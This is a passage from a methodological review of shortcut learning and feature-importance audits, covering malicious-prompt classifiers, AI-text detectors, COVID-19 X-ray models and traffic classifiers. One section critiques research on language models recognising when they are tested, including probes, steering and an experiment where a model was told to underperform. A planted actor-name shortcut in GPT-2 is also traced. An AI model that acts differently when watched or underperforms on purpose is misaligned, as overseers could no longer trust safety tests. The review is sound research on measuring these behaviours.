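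Eleven of the 14 flagged features depended on one of three entirely malicious datasets, and retention is good at finding markers of this type. However, the retention analysis treated the two datasets with the same system prompt as separate sources. This probably mattered little because one of them has only 114 prompts, but two large datasets with a common prompt could have kept a marker's weight high, as A and B do for S.

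Fomin also divides the 14 features into eight "pure" shortcuts, which reveal the dataset, and six context-dependent features, which are at least 1.5 times as common in malicious prompts as in benign ones. This criterion doesn't separate the two types well. A marker of an entirely malicious dataset would count as context-dependent because it occurs mostly in malicious prompts. So would S, which is 5.7 times as common in positives as in negatives. Raising the threshold from 1.5 to 2 leaves only one context-dependent feature.

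### Does a low retention identify a harmful feature?

Fomin proposes using retention to correct explanations. The correction multiplies the usual score, value times weight (zⱼwⱼ), by retention (rⱼ), so features with low retention move down the ranking. This changed the top 20 features for 98.1 per cent of 1,000 prompts. The features that dropped out had an average retention of 0.265, compared with 0.990 for those that replaced them.

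The difference follows from the formula, so it does not confirm Fomin's claim that the correction filters out dataset-dependent features. Multiplying by retention pushes out features with low retention whether or not retention measures anything useful, and random numbers in place of rⱼ would produce a similar difference. In the four-source example, the correction reduces the average attribution of S from 1.73 to 1.56 and leaves that of G at 0.85, so S still ranks first.

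A better test is to delete the flagged features and see whether the classifier improves on held-out datasets. When Fomin deleted all 14, the average AUC on the six mixed datasets fell from 0.867 to 0.866. Results on individual datasets changed by between −2.4 and +2.8 points. Fomin concludes that other features compensate, and doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap between cross-validation and held-out results.

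The test couldn't have shown much. About 43 per cent of the top 200 features had a retention below 0.5, so deleting 14 left roughly 70 similar features. The six mixed datasets are also where a marker of a one-class source should matter least. With Gemma, deleting 22 flagged features raised held-out accuracy by 0.7 points, a small change in the expected direction.

Another result suggests that the share of features with low retention is a poor guide to performance. Fomin read the activations at the end of the input instead of at the end of the user's message. This raised the share from 30 to 46 per cent, but it also raised the average AUC on the mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.904.

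Fomin compared features above and below the 0.5 threshold on four other measures too, and those above did better on all of them. Three of the measures describe how well a feature separates the classes in the pool. They can't validate retention, because S would do very well on them. The fourth is more useful. It takes the share of positives that have the feature in each source and computes

1 − (standard deviation of the shares) / (mean of the shares).

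For G, the share is 70 per cent everywhere, so the result is 1. For S, the shares are 100, 100, 0 and 0 per cent, so the result is 0. This measure needs no refitting, takes little compute, and detects the shared marker that retention misses. In Fomin's data, it averaged 0.45 for features above the retention threshold and 0.15 for those below. A feature with a low value deserves a closer look, but it isn't necessarily a shortcut, since a genuine cue may occur in only some types of malicious prompt.

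### Removing the source from the activations

Fomin tried to remove a classifier's information about the source while keeping its information about the label. He found the 16 directions in the activations that best predict the dataset and projected them out, so that the classifier could no longer use them. Accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points on average, but it rose by 21.4 points on one dataset and fell by 34.4 on another. As a control, Fomin removed 16 random directions ten times, which changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average.

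The malicious-prompt classifier also relied on the 16 directions more than chance would explain. Those directions contained 9.2 per cent of the norm of its weights, compared with 0.4 per cent for random directions. Fomin interprets both results as a partial overlap between the signals for the dataset and for malicious content.

That seems right, but some overlap is expected with these data. Eleven of the 17 datasets have only one class, so a source classifier has to separate malicious datasets from benign ones, and any genuine sign of malicious content helps it do so. Removing the 16 directions therefore probably removes some of that genuine signal too. A fairer test would find the directions separately among malicious and benign prompts, as suggested earlier for source classifiers.

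Fomin also tried several ways of reweighting the training data:

| Change in training | Change in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weight each prompt by 1 / size of its dataset | −1.0 points |
| Weight each prompt by 1 / square root of that size | −0.5 points |
| Balance the categories of prompt | −0.8 points |
| Balance the classes in each dataset | 0.0 points |
| Balance the classes overall | −0.1 points |

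None of these methods can supply the missing class in a one-class dataset. Giving more weight to a small, entirely malicious dataset even strengthens the link between its markers and the label. Finally, Fomin trained the classifier against an adversary that tries to predict which dataset an example came from. This added 0.4 points, but the effects on individual datasets were large and unstable.

### Two corpora, two rankings

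Many researchers train a separate model on each dataset and compare the rankings, instead of refitting one model without each source. Pudasaini and colleagues did this for detectors of AI-written text, using two corpora from 2025 competitions, PAN and COLING. The top feature by SHAP was the diversity of parts of speech in the PAN detector, while the top two in the COLING detector were the number of paragraphs and how well the text compresses. Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that the detectors learned patterns specific to each corpus.

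That may well be true, but different rankings have several other possible causes. The most basic is the spread of the features. In a linear model, the average size of a feature's SHAP value is

|weight| × average distance of the feature from its mean,

so the same weight gives a different attribution when the feature varies less. G has an average attribution of 0.85 in the four-source example, where half the items have it. In a corpus where 95 per cent of the items had it, a weight of 1.69 would give only 0.16. PAN and COLING differ a great deal in this way. Human texts average 26 paragraphs in PAN and 7 in COLING, for example.

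Part-of-speech diversity, the top PAN feature, may not be the same measurement in both corpora. Pudasaini and colleagues define it as an entropy and report an average for human texts of about 2.3 in PAN and 12.0 in COLING. An entropy of 12 bits would require about 4,000 tags, and taggers of this kind use a few dozen at most. Either the calculation differed between the corpora or the published values are wrong, and in both cases the feature's two ranks aren't comparable.

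Correlated features are another likely cause of the disagreement between rankings, because importance can shift from one to another. The feature set includes several measures of length, several of vocabulary and three counts of part-of-speech sequences. Pudasaini and colleagues also selected the best 30 of 38 features separately for each corpus, so a feature could be missing from one ranking because a near-duplicate took its place. Without rankings from several training seeds on the same corpus, one can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the corpora. A simple control would be to split each corpus at random, train a separate model on each half and compare their rankings before comparing across corpora.

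Some of the disagreement may also be legitimate, because the machine texts were produced in different ways. The human texts differ too, since some of the writers in PAN deliberately disguised their style.

A more serious problem is that the COLING detector barely outperforms a rule that calls every text machine-written. Its F1 was about 0.80, while the rule would score 0.77 because 63 per cent of the 10,000 test texts were machine-written. The published error counts show that the detector nearly followed this rule, flagging 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts. In the transfer tests, detectors trained on COLING had an F1 of 0.78 to 0.83 on PAN, which Pudasaini and colleagues describe as comparable to their performance on COLING, but the rule would score 0.78 there. Detectors trained on PAN scored between 0.67 and 0.77 on COLING, no better than the rule.

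So the comparison is largely between a detector that works on its own corpus and one that hardly works on any. The COLING detector's errors are the strongest evidence for a shortcut. The machine texts it caught had a median of one paragraph, as did the human texts it wrongly flagged, while the human texts it recognised had a median of 17. This is what one would expect if it treated single-paragraph texts as machine-written. The wrongly flagged texts were also much shorter on average (221 words against 421), so text length could explain part of the pattern.

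### Feature groups on new domains and generators

El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues avoid most of these problems in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026). They computed the same 284 features for texts from 10 domains and 30 language models, and every domain had both human and machine texts. They sorted the features into 11 groups and retrained a linear classifier with each group removed in turn. This accounts for correlation between features in the same group, and the score doesn't depend on the features' scale as an average attribution does.

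The table shows macro-F1 for some of the groups. The first column of scores is for familiar domains and generators, and the second is for four new domains with texts from two new generators:

| Group removed | Familiar | New |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.832 | 0.811 |
| Lexical richness | 0.689 | 0.575 |
| Parts of speech | 0.821 | 0.799 |
| Information measures | 0.817 | 0.828 |
| Psycholinguistic | 0.829 | 0.834 |
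| Morphology | 0.831 | 0.840 |
| Readability | 0.833 | 0.810 |

Lexical richness, which measures how varied a text's vocabulary is, has only three features but matters far more than any other group. Removing it lowered the score for every domain that El Attar and colleagues held out, by 2.0 to 27.8 points, and for every held-out family of language models, by 3 to 18 points. The information measures improved performance on familiar data but reduced it on new data, as a context-dependent shortcut would. Most features seem to depend on the data, as Pudasaini and colleagues claim, but at least one group, lexical richness, doesn't.

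Removing four feature groups together raised the score on new data from 0.811 to 0.899, and removing lexical richness alone raised it to 0.894. The gain from removing all four is probably an overestimate, because El Attar and colleagues chose the order of removal based on the groups' effects on the same test data.

Lexical richness could also be a shared shortcut, like S. In the main data, every machine text continued the first 30 words of a human text. Many measures of vocabulary change with text length, because longer texts repeat more words. If the machine texts were consistently longer or shorter than the human ones, lexical richness would predict the label in every domain, and holding out domains wouldn't reveal the shortcut. Matching the texts by length would be an easy check.

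Mady, Reschke and Schuller (2026), in *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators*, reach a partly different conclusion. They added 30 linguistic features to a language-model detector, trained it on one dataset and tested it on another. Removing readability features lowered balanced accuracy by 1.65 points, removing vocabulary features lowered it by 1.52, and removing other groups lowered it less. They call these two groups the most critical, whereas readability made almost no difference in El Attar and colleagues' study.

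The differences between the feature groups are too small to rank them. Across five training seeds, the full detector's balanced accuracy on the second dataset had a standard deviation of 1.04 points, about as large as most of the effects. Versions with only one feature group scored between 80.8 and 83.2 per cent, and the full detector averaged 83.15 per cent. The groups seem largely interchangeable once the language model has processed the text.

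When the best threshold differs between sources, it can also look as if the features have changed. Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026), in *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, trained a detector on a varied collection and tested it on short news articles. The detector still ranked the texts almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.995. But the threshold of 0.5 was wrong for the new data, so the detector caught only 48 per cent of the machine texts, while wrongly flagging just one of 1,199 human texts.

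Morloher and colleagues used SHAP to find the words that pushed the detector towards the label "machine", including "if", "interested" and "questions". They suggest that the detector responds to the helpful tone of a chatbot. This is a reasonable hypothesis about the detector's successes, but the word list comes from a single training run and 50 correctly classified machine texts, so it does little to explain the misses. For those, they relied on a few individual examples.

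A feature's importance can't transfer to data in which the feature never occurs. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes a competition entry by the company WritersLogic for detecting machine-written solutions to problems. The training data were all mathematics, and 84 per cent of the test data came from other subjects. One of the strongest features, a "Final Answer" heading typical of one language model, occurred in 93.6 per cent of the training data and in none of the test data. The classifier's macro-F1 was 0.97 in validation and 0.69 on the test data.

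Condrey recommends computing how often each feature occurs in new data before trusting its importance, which needs no labels and takes minutes. Condrey also calls an absent feature "dead", meaning it contributes nothing, which is too optimistic. If a new source lacked S, the model in the four-source example would call every item negative, even though its AUC within that source would still be 0.70. Removing such features doesn't fully solve the problem either. Condrey deleted five of them and added seven vocabulary measures that occur in every text, and the test score was still 0.69.

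## Changing the suspected feature and observing the output

Weights, attributions and held-out scores are indirect evidence about what a model uses. The direct test is to change a suspected feature, leave everything else alone and see whether the output changes. An auditor can do this in four ways, and it makes sense to try them in this order:

1. Edit the input, for example by deleting a template's opening phrase. Ideally, nothing else changes.
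2. Use a crossed test set, in which the suspected shortcut and the label vary independently or in opposite directions. This suits features that are hard to edit convincingly, such as the traces of a scanner.
3. Switch off an internal feature, such as a sparse-autoencoder feature or one component of a language model. This helps when nobody can point to the feature in the input.
4. Remove the feature from the data and retrain.

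Removing the suspected feature and retraining shows how well a model could do without it. But retraining produces a new model, so this doesn't test whether the audited model depends on the feature.

In the four-source example, the model with S and G is right on 85 per cent of the pool. The table shows its accuracy, in per cent, after each intervention:

| Intervention | Applied to S | Applied to G |
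|---|---|---|
| Flip the feature on every item | 15 | 85 |
| Use a crossed test set | 50 | 85 |
| Set the feature's contribution to zero | 50 | 85 |
| Set the contribution to its average | 70 | 85 |
| Remove the feature and retrain | 70 | 85 |

Flipping S means deleting the marker where it is present and adding it where it is absent. This moves every item's sum by 3.47, and every sum is within 2.58 of zero, so every decision reverses. Flipping G reverses no decisions, though it changes every item's probability by 0.22.

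The pool contains only 300 positives without S and 300 negatives with it, so a balanced test set that crosses S with the label can have at most 300 items in each of its four cells. If every positive came from A and B and every negative from C and D, two of the cells would be empty, and the auditor would have to edit items to fill them.

The result of switching off S depends on the value that replaces its contribution. With a contribution of zero, every item resembles one from C or D, and the model classifies them all as negative. With the average contribution of 1.73, S favours neither class, so G determines the prediction.

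### Swapping markers on COVID-19 X-rays

DeGrave and colleagues combined several of these tests in a 2020 preprint auditing COVID-19 detectors, which led to a 2021 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They built their first dataset with a method used for many published detectors. The positives came from a repository of 408 X-rays collected from websites and figures in scientific papers, while the negatives came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital. Every systematic difference between the two collections therefore predicted the label perfectly.

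The networks did very well on new images from the same two collections but lost half of their predictive performance on a second dataset, from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did much worse on the first dataset, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region and research team.

The researchers tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better on the outside data. The drop also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. They tested this because many of the Spanish positives had only a positive laboratory test, so the positives from scientific papers might have shown more obvious disease.

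Attribution maps were computed to find out what the networks used, with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many reference images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm and the laterality markers, which are letters that show which side of the body is which. These markers had a different style in each collection.

The watermark experiments showed that an attribution map can highlight a bright symbol even when the network ignores it, so the maps alone are weak evidence that a network relies on a marker. DeGrave and colleagues therefore swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The swap lowered the predicted log odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 for the positive image, dividing the odds by about 280, and raised the log odds by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million.

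As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The published p-values imply that none of these swaps lowered the positive image's score as much as swapping the markers did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. In another test, they edited an image of a patient without COVID-19, moving the shoulders to the top, where shoulders tended to appear in the positive collection. This raised the log odds by 6.57, and again only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.

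This is good evidence that the networks used the markers, largely because of the control. However, the figures describe a single pair of images, so the p-values show that the marker was unusual among the patches in that pair, but not how often a swap would change the result elsewhere. The random patches match the marker in size but mostly not in contrast. Swapping in a different bright symbol that is equally common in both collections would be a stricter control.

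The audit also tested reconstructions, not the published detectors. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, researchers in this field usually published directions for training a model but not the trained model, so the team built a representative detector and audited hundreds of variations. The Allen School (2021), the team's computer science school, reported that at least one published detector, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, possibly only for research.

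DeGrave and colleagues warn that, as with patient position, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back about as well at new hospitals as at familiar ones. If either cue is related to COVID-19 in both places, a detector can use it and still pass an external test. Editing the cue in the image avoids this problem, because the output of a detector that relies on it changes whether or not the shortcut works at the new hospital.

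### Edits that confuse the model

An output can also change because the edited input is unlike anything in the training data. Yu, Lin and colleagues studied this in *Shortcut in Generalization* (2026), using classifiers that sort encrypted internet traffic into types. Each packet of data carries the IP addresses of the machines that sent and received it. If a type of traffic in the dataset comes from only a few machines, their addresses reveal the label.

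They replaced the addresses with zeros, first only in the test data and then in both the training and the test data. The table shows the macro-F1, in per cent, of three classifiers:

| Classifier | Original addresses | Zeros in testing only | Zeros in training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| YaTC | 99.4 | 88.4 | 99.5 |
| NetMamba | 99.4 | 86.4 | 99.4 |
| ET-BERT | 82.4 | 4.3 | 35.3 |

YaTC and NetMamba lost between 11 and 13 points when the zeros appeared only in testing, and retraining recovered all of the loss. Yu and colleagues conclude that the loss was mostly a reaction to unfamiliar input. ET-BERT was still 47.1 points below its original score after retraining. Yu and colleagues say the addresses may have contained information that nothing else could replace, zeros may not suit the representation that ET-BERT learned in pretraining, or both.

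The conclusion about YaTC and NetMamba doesn't quite follow. The original classifiers may well have used the addresses, while the retrained ones learned to use something else that works equally well. Another of the study's results suggests this. When Yu and colleagues gave each connection new addresses instead of zeros, the two classifiers lost almost as much, 10 to 11 points. The unfamiliarity of the zeros therefore can't fully explain the loss, although the new addresses may also have been unfamiliar.

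A better edit would swap addresses between types of traffic, so that every value is familiar from training but some are misleading. Hidayat's bachelor's thesis, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2026), compared familiar and unfamiliar replacements directly. He pasted handwritten digits onto photographs and gave each digit its own set of backgrounds in training, so that the background alone revealed the answer. One test set reassigned these backgrounds to different digits, and the other used photographs that were not in the training data.

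With four backgrounds per digit, a single small network was right 37.5 per cent of the time on reassigned backgrounds and 45.7 per cent on new ones. For an average of eight networks, the figures were 42.1 and 67.6 per cent. Reassigned backgrounds mislead a network that relies on them, while new backgrounds just remove the shortcut. New backgrounds also add unfamiliar scenery, though, so a failure on them is harder to interpret.

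Hidayat also measured the background-follow rate, which is how often the network predicts the digit that the background was paired with in training. Unlike accuracy, this rate separates following the shortcut from general confusion. With eight backgrounds per digit, averaging eight networks instead of using one raised accuracy from 71.3 to 88.4 per cent and lowered the follow rate from 26.9 to 16.3 per cent. Because 88.4 and 16.3 add up to more than 100, some reassigned backgrounds must still have matched their digit. An auditor should leave such items out, because following the shortcut gives the right answer on them.

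Two precautions help with any edit. One is to add a placebo edit that disturbs the input as much as the real edit but leaves the marker unchanged, as Voznyuk and Grabovoy did when they rewrapped the lines of abstracts. The other is to edit in both directions. If adding a marker raises the score and removing it lowers the score, as with the X-rays, the unfamiliarity of the edited inputs is an unlikely explanation, because it would have to shift the score in opposite directions.

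### Crossing format and context

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If a model behaves better in tests than in real use, safety tests will be misleading, so researchers have trained probes to detect this awareness in the model's activations. Most of these probes are trained on benchmark questions and real chats, which differ in format as well as in context.

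Devbunova's standard probe, trained this way, took chat messages in benchmark format for tests. She also trained a "paired" probe on all four combinations of format and context. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classed as tests, in per cent:

| Context and format | Origin of the prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | Three benchmarks (MMLU, ARC, GSM8K) | 98.8 | 98.5 |
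| Test, casual format | First lines of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning benchmark | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Real use, casual format | Opening messages from ShareGPT, a chat collection | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Real use, benchmark format | ShareGPT messages rewritten by the model DeepSeek-V3 | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe's output follows format almost perfectly. Devbunova had matched the lengths of its two training sets, so length does not explain this. She also checked the rewritten messages for answers that DeepSeek-V3 had added by mistake. After she removed these, the probe classed about 95 per cent of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests, up from between 55 and 70 per cent.

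She concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying context, but her data can't show that. Each row of the table has its own origin and only one label, so a probe that recognised the origins would classify every prompt correctly. The paired probe was tested on a random fifth of the same data, so it had already trained on prompts of every origin. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote only chat messages, so any trace of its style also indicates real use.

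The MuTual row is the most suspicious. The probe classed every MuTual prompt as a test, although each was only the first line of a dialogue, with no question, and contained little that could identify it as a test. Devbunova herself calls the first line an approximation. These prompts are also shorter than the others, which would have made them easy to recognise.

She ran both probes on something close to a held-out source, 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, and neither probe classified any of them as a test. Many of these prompts are plain harmful requests that a real user might also send, which partly explains the result. But it still suggests that the paired probe had not learned to recognize tests in general. A fairer experiment would have DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the benchmark questions too, and would hold out at least one source for each label.

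Devbunova's results come from a single small model, but Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues later had 32 open models classify her prompts themselves (*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, 2026). The best AUC was 0.622. Two models that had done moderately well on ordinary transcripts, with AUCs of 0.676 and 0.644, fell to 0.508 and 0.491 on her prompts. The dependence on format is therefore not limited to one model, but the experiment used the same prompts, so it has the same problem with their origins.

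### The case for evaluation awareness

None of this shows that models can't recognise tests, and Devbunova doesn't claim that it does. Format can be legitimate evidence of a test, since real users seldom send questions with four lettered answers. A chat message rewritten as an exam question may effectively have become one, so classing it as a test isn't clearly a mistake.

Defenders can also point to probes that could not have learned format in training. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained probes on 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. In six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the probes separated real chats from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. But the chats and the benchmark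 also differ in format, so the test data has the confound that the training pairs avoided.

In the influential paper *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) reported an AUC of 0.816 for a probe on a model with 70 billion parameters. Prompt length alone gave 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598, so they concluded that the probe had found more than superficial cues. But those baselines were too weak. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) trained a classifier on word counts from the same test set, and it reached 0.993. Words such as "choices" and "would" indicated a test, while "write" and "message" indicated real use. The comparison favours the word counts, since that classifier trained on labels from the test set and the probe didn't. Still, a test set this easy to separate by vocabulary can't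 show that a probe has detected anything deeper.

Noël also varied the wording of the prompts used to build the probe, while keeping the task text identical. Across 36 combinations of wording, the correlation between model size and the probe's score in four models ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. A researcher could find that awareness rises or falls with model size, depending on the wording. Noël presents this as a problem with the measurement and takes no position on whether models represent being tested.

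Nayan and colleagues appear to offer stronger support. They trained probes on the test set that Noël later criticised, then had the held-out prompts rewritten. The rewriting lowered one model's own accuracy at spotting tests from 57.5 to 33.8 per cent, but the probes kept an AUC of at least 0.98. Nayan and colleagues conclude that the internal signal survives changes in format. However, the rewrites preserved the meaning, and probably much of the vocabulary, so the probes could have kept their scores by detecting the same topics and words as Noël's classifier.

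The best evidence comes from steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs. When Nayan and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter model at three layers, the success rate of harmful requests rose or fell by 7.5 percentage points. Random directions had no such effect. When Heidari and colleagues steered four of their models towards "evaluation", the models mentioned being tested more often, with scores rising by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. These results show that the directions influence behaviour, which a direction that only reflected format would not necessarily do.

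It is less clear what the directions represent. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that a steering direction can overlap with the direction that controls refusals, so steering might reduce refusals directly rather than by making the model believe it is in real use. Nayan and colleagues' results hint at this. Steering towards "evaluation" made their model comply with more harmful requests, but telling 35 models that a grader would assess the answer made them comply with fewer on average.

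Controls with unrelated directions are important for the same reason. Nguyen and colleagues instructed their model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6 to 15.6 per cent. Adding a sentence to the prompt recovered 83 per cent of the loss, while steering with their probes recovered less than 5 per cent. The best sparse-autoencoder feature recovered 25 per cent, only slightly more than the 22 per cent recovered by an unrelated feature for Japanese emoticons.

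The defenders have a reasonable case that models respond to signs of being tested, but a much weaker case that any current probe measures this response separately from format.

### Tracing a shortcut inside a language model

Steering shows that a direction can influence the output, but not how the model normally processes a shortcut. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, traced that process for a shortcut they had planted. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In 0.3 per cent of the training reviews, they replaced an actor's name with that of a "good" actor, who appeared only in positive reviews, or a "bad" actor, who appeared only in negative ones.

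They then tested the model on reviews in which only the name varied. The table shows its accuracy in per cent:

| Review | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8 | 84.1 | 54.3 |
| Negative | 33.4 | 69.9 | 87.4 |

Editing the suspected feature creates a crossed test set in which the cause of any change in output is clear. A name that contradicted the review lowered accuracy by 33 points on average, although the names appeared in only about 70 of nearly 25,000 training reviews.

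To find the parts of the model responsible, the researchers used a method called path patching. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a review with the bad actor's name.
2. Run it on the same review with a random name of the same length and gender, and store the activations of every component.
3. Run it on the original review again, but replace one component's activation with the stored one. If the output changes a lot, that component helps to carry the effect of the name.

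Most of the effect passed through a few attention heads (components that move information from one word's position to another) in the last layers. These heads attended especially to the actor's name and pushed the output towards a label. Repeating the procedure one step further back showed that the heads relied on information that earlier layers, especially the first, had attached to the name.

To check whether they had found all the components that matter, Eshuijs and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They took reviews with a random name and replaced only the activations along the traced path with those from the bad actor's version. This reproduced a little over half of the name's effect on positive reviews and about 69 per cent of its effect on negative ones, so the rest must have passed through other paths in the model.

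With the heads switched off, a contradictory name lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30, while accuracy on the original reviews changed by less than a point. The bad actor's name lowered accuracy on positive reviews by only 1 point, but the good actor's name still lowered it on negative reviews by 11. The published tracing concentrated on the bad actor, so the effect of the good actor's name may have depended more on other components.

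Eshuijs and colleagues acknowledge that later heads can compensate for ones that are switched off. A component may therefore normally be important even if intervening on it has little effect. An actor's name is also an unusually easy shortcut to trace because it occupies a few known words, whereas a benchmark's format is spread over the whole prompt and would be harder to trace.

### When another feature takes over

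Redundant features can mislead an auditor at every level, from edits to retraining. Suppose the four-source example again contains S′, the exact copy of S, and the model divides the weight of 3.47 equally between them. If the auditor flips S alone, every item has exactly one of the two markers. The markers therefore add the same 1.73 to every sum, G determines the decision, and accuracy is 70 per cent. The model would seem to rely only partly on S and use a genuine cue as a backup. But flipping both markers reverses every decision.

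Retraining without S doesn't expose the shortcut either, because the new model would use S′ instead and accuracy would stay at 85 per cent. Accuracy would fall to 70 per cent only if both markers were removed.

In the traffic study, Yu and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They ranked 22 packet fields with four importance measures and three random seeds, which gave 12 rankings for each dataset. In one dataset, the receiver's address was among the top five fields in 8 of the 12 rankings, yet removing it and retraining a simple linear classifier raised the macro-F1 by 0.4 points. The sender's address was in the top five in 11 rankings, and removing it lowered the score by 22.4 points. Both fields often ranked high, but only the sender's address contains much information that the other fields can't replace.

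A small drop in accuracy after retraining is therefore weak evidence that a feature is harmless, as when Fomin deleted 14 suspected shortcuts but left dozens of similar ones in place. It is better to remove a whole group of related markers at once and then train a new source classifier on what remains. If the classifier's guesses about the source still predict the label well among items without the deleted markers, the retrained detector has other source markers to learn from. The detector's accuracy then shows how replaceable the deleted features were, but is little evidence of how well it would do without any source markers.

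## Rebalancing the pool and ranking the features again

Once an auditor has found a shortcut, they can change the training data so that the source no longer predicts the label. A model trained on the new data gains nothing from recognising the source alone. Its ranking is therefore easier to read, because a feature now has to do more than reveal the source to come out on top. There are six common ways to do this:

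| Method | What the auditor does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Keeps only comparable positives and negatives, for example from the same source and of similar length | The auditor has thought of every difference that matters |
| Reweighting | Gives more weight to items whose label is rare in their source | Every source has both classes, and its rare items are typical of their class |
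| Collecting the missing class | Adds negatives to mostly positive sources, and the reverse | The new items go through the same pipeline as the old ones |
| Harmonising | Shifts and rescales each feature so that the sources look alike | Differences between sources are purely technical |
| Adversarial training | Penalises the detector if a second network can tell the source from its internal features | The genuine signal is separable from the source |
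| Varying style | Adds items of both classes in many styles | New sources will differ in the ways that the auditor has varied |

In the four-source example, matching on source means keeping 100 positives and 100 negatives each from A and C, and 200 of each from both B and D, which leaves only 1,200 of the 4,000 items. Balancing the pool by collecting data would take 2,800 new items: 800 negatives from A, 600 negatives from B, 800 positives from C and 600 positives from D. If these came from a different pipeline, they could carry their own marker, as may have happened with the rewritten chat messages in Devbunova's paired training data.

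### Reweighting the four-source example

Reweighting keeps every item but changes how much each one counts in training. The weight of an item with label y is

w = p(y) / p(y | source),

which is the label's share in the pool divided by its share in the item's source. The weights are 0.56 for positives and 5 for negatives in A, and 0.63 and 2.5 in B. In C and D, the values for positives and negatives are swapped. The 900 positives in A then have a total weight of 500, as do its 100 negatives, and the same is true of every other source.

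S is now equally common among positives and negatives, so its weight in the logistic regression falls from 3.47 to 0. The weight of G stays at 1.69, because G has the same link with the label in every source. G now determines every decision, and accuracy falls from 85 to 70 per cent. This is the model's real skill within each source, so the lower number is more informative. (If someone planned to use the detector only on these four sources, with the same shares of positives, the original model would still be the better choice.)

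Unequal weights make estimates less precise. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw² = 4,000² / 8,681 ≈ 1,840,

which is the number of equally weighted items from a balanced pool that would give about the same precision. The cost for G is smaller than this suggests. Its weight has a standard error of about 0.10 both before and after reweighting, because the original model could already predict most items from S, and easily predicted items provide little information about G.

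A more serious concern is that rebalancing gives a few items a lot of weight. If ten of A's negatives have the wrong label, they make up 1 per cent of its items but 5 per cent of its weight. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) makes the related objection that a rare class may have too few examples to show what defines it, so a classifier can still learn a shortcut that happens to fit them.

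If every item in A were positive, the formula would divide by zero, and the auditor would have to collect negatives from A or leave the dataset out. Most of the datasets in Fomin's pool have this problem.

Balancing does fairly well in practice when both classes are available. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, compared ordinary training with 17 alternatives on three text pools, each with two sources. In training, about 80 per cent of one source's texts were positive and 20 per cent of the other's, as in sources B and D. In the test data, these shares were reversed. The table shows accuracy for the combination of source and label on which each method did worst:

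| Training method | Drug abuse in clinical notes | Death in hospital | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Discarding common items | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Repeating rare items | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Adversarial | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Adversarial within each class | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

The two simple methods had the best averages. The difference between them is well within the variation across training seeds, but notably, throwing data away did no harm. One possible reason is that a large network can fit every training item almost perfectly, in which case giving some items more weight may change little.

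Adversarial training did no better than ordinary training. The basic version also penalises correct answers when sources differ in their share of positives. A perfect detector would call 90 per cent of source A's items positive and 10 per cent of source C's, so its output would help identify the source, which is what the penalty discourages. Applying the penalty separately to positives and negatives avoids this in theory, but it didn't help here. Fomin's adversary also produced very little improvement.

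Tan and colleagues studied only two sources at a time, and they note that balancing gets much harder with many rare categories, because the rarest one limits how much data can be kept. To check whether rebalancing worked, they suggest varying the link between source and label in the test data. With ordinary training, accuracy in the worst group changed almost linearly as that link varied. After successful rebalancing, it should barely change.

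### Harmonising features across sources

Medical researchers often keep all their data and correct the features instead. The most popular method, ComBat, comes from genomics and is now common for brain scans. For each feature, it estimates how far each source is shifted and stretched relative to the others. If y is the original value, the harmonised value is

y* = (y − α − βx − γ) / δ + α + βx.

Here α is the feature's overall level, and γ and δ are the source's offset and scale. The optional variable x, such as a patient's age, has an effect β that the user wants to preserve.

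Without x, ComBat treats every average difference between sources as technical. In the four-source example, this removes S, which is constant within each source. But it would also remove the difference in G, which is present in 66 per cent of A's items and 34 per cent of C's because A has more positives. Shifting every source to the same average reduces the gap in G between positives and negatives from 0.40 to 0.20.

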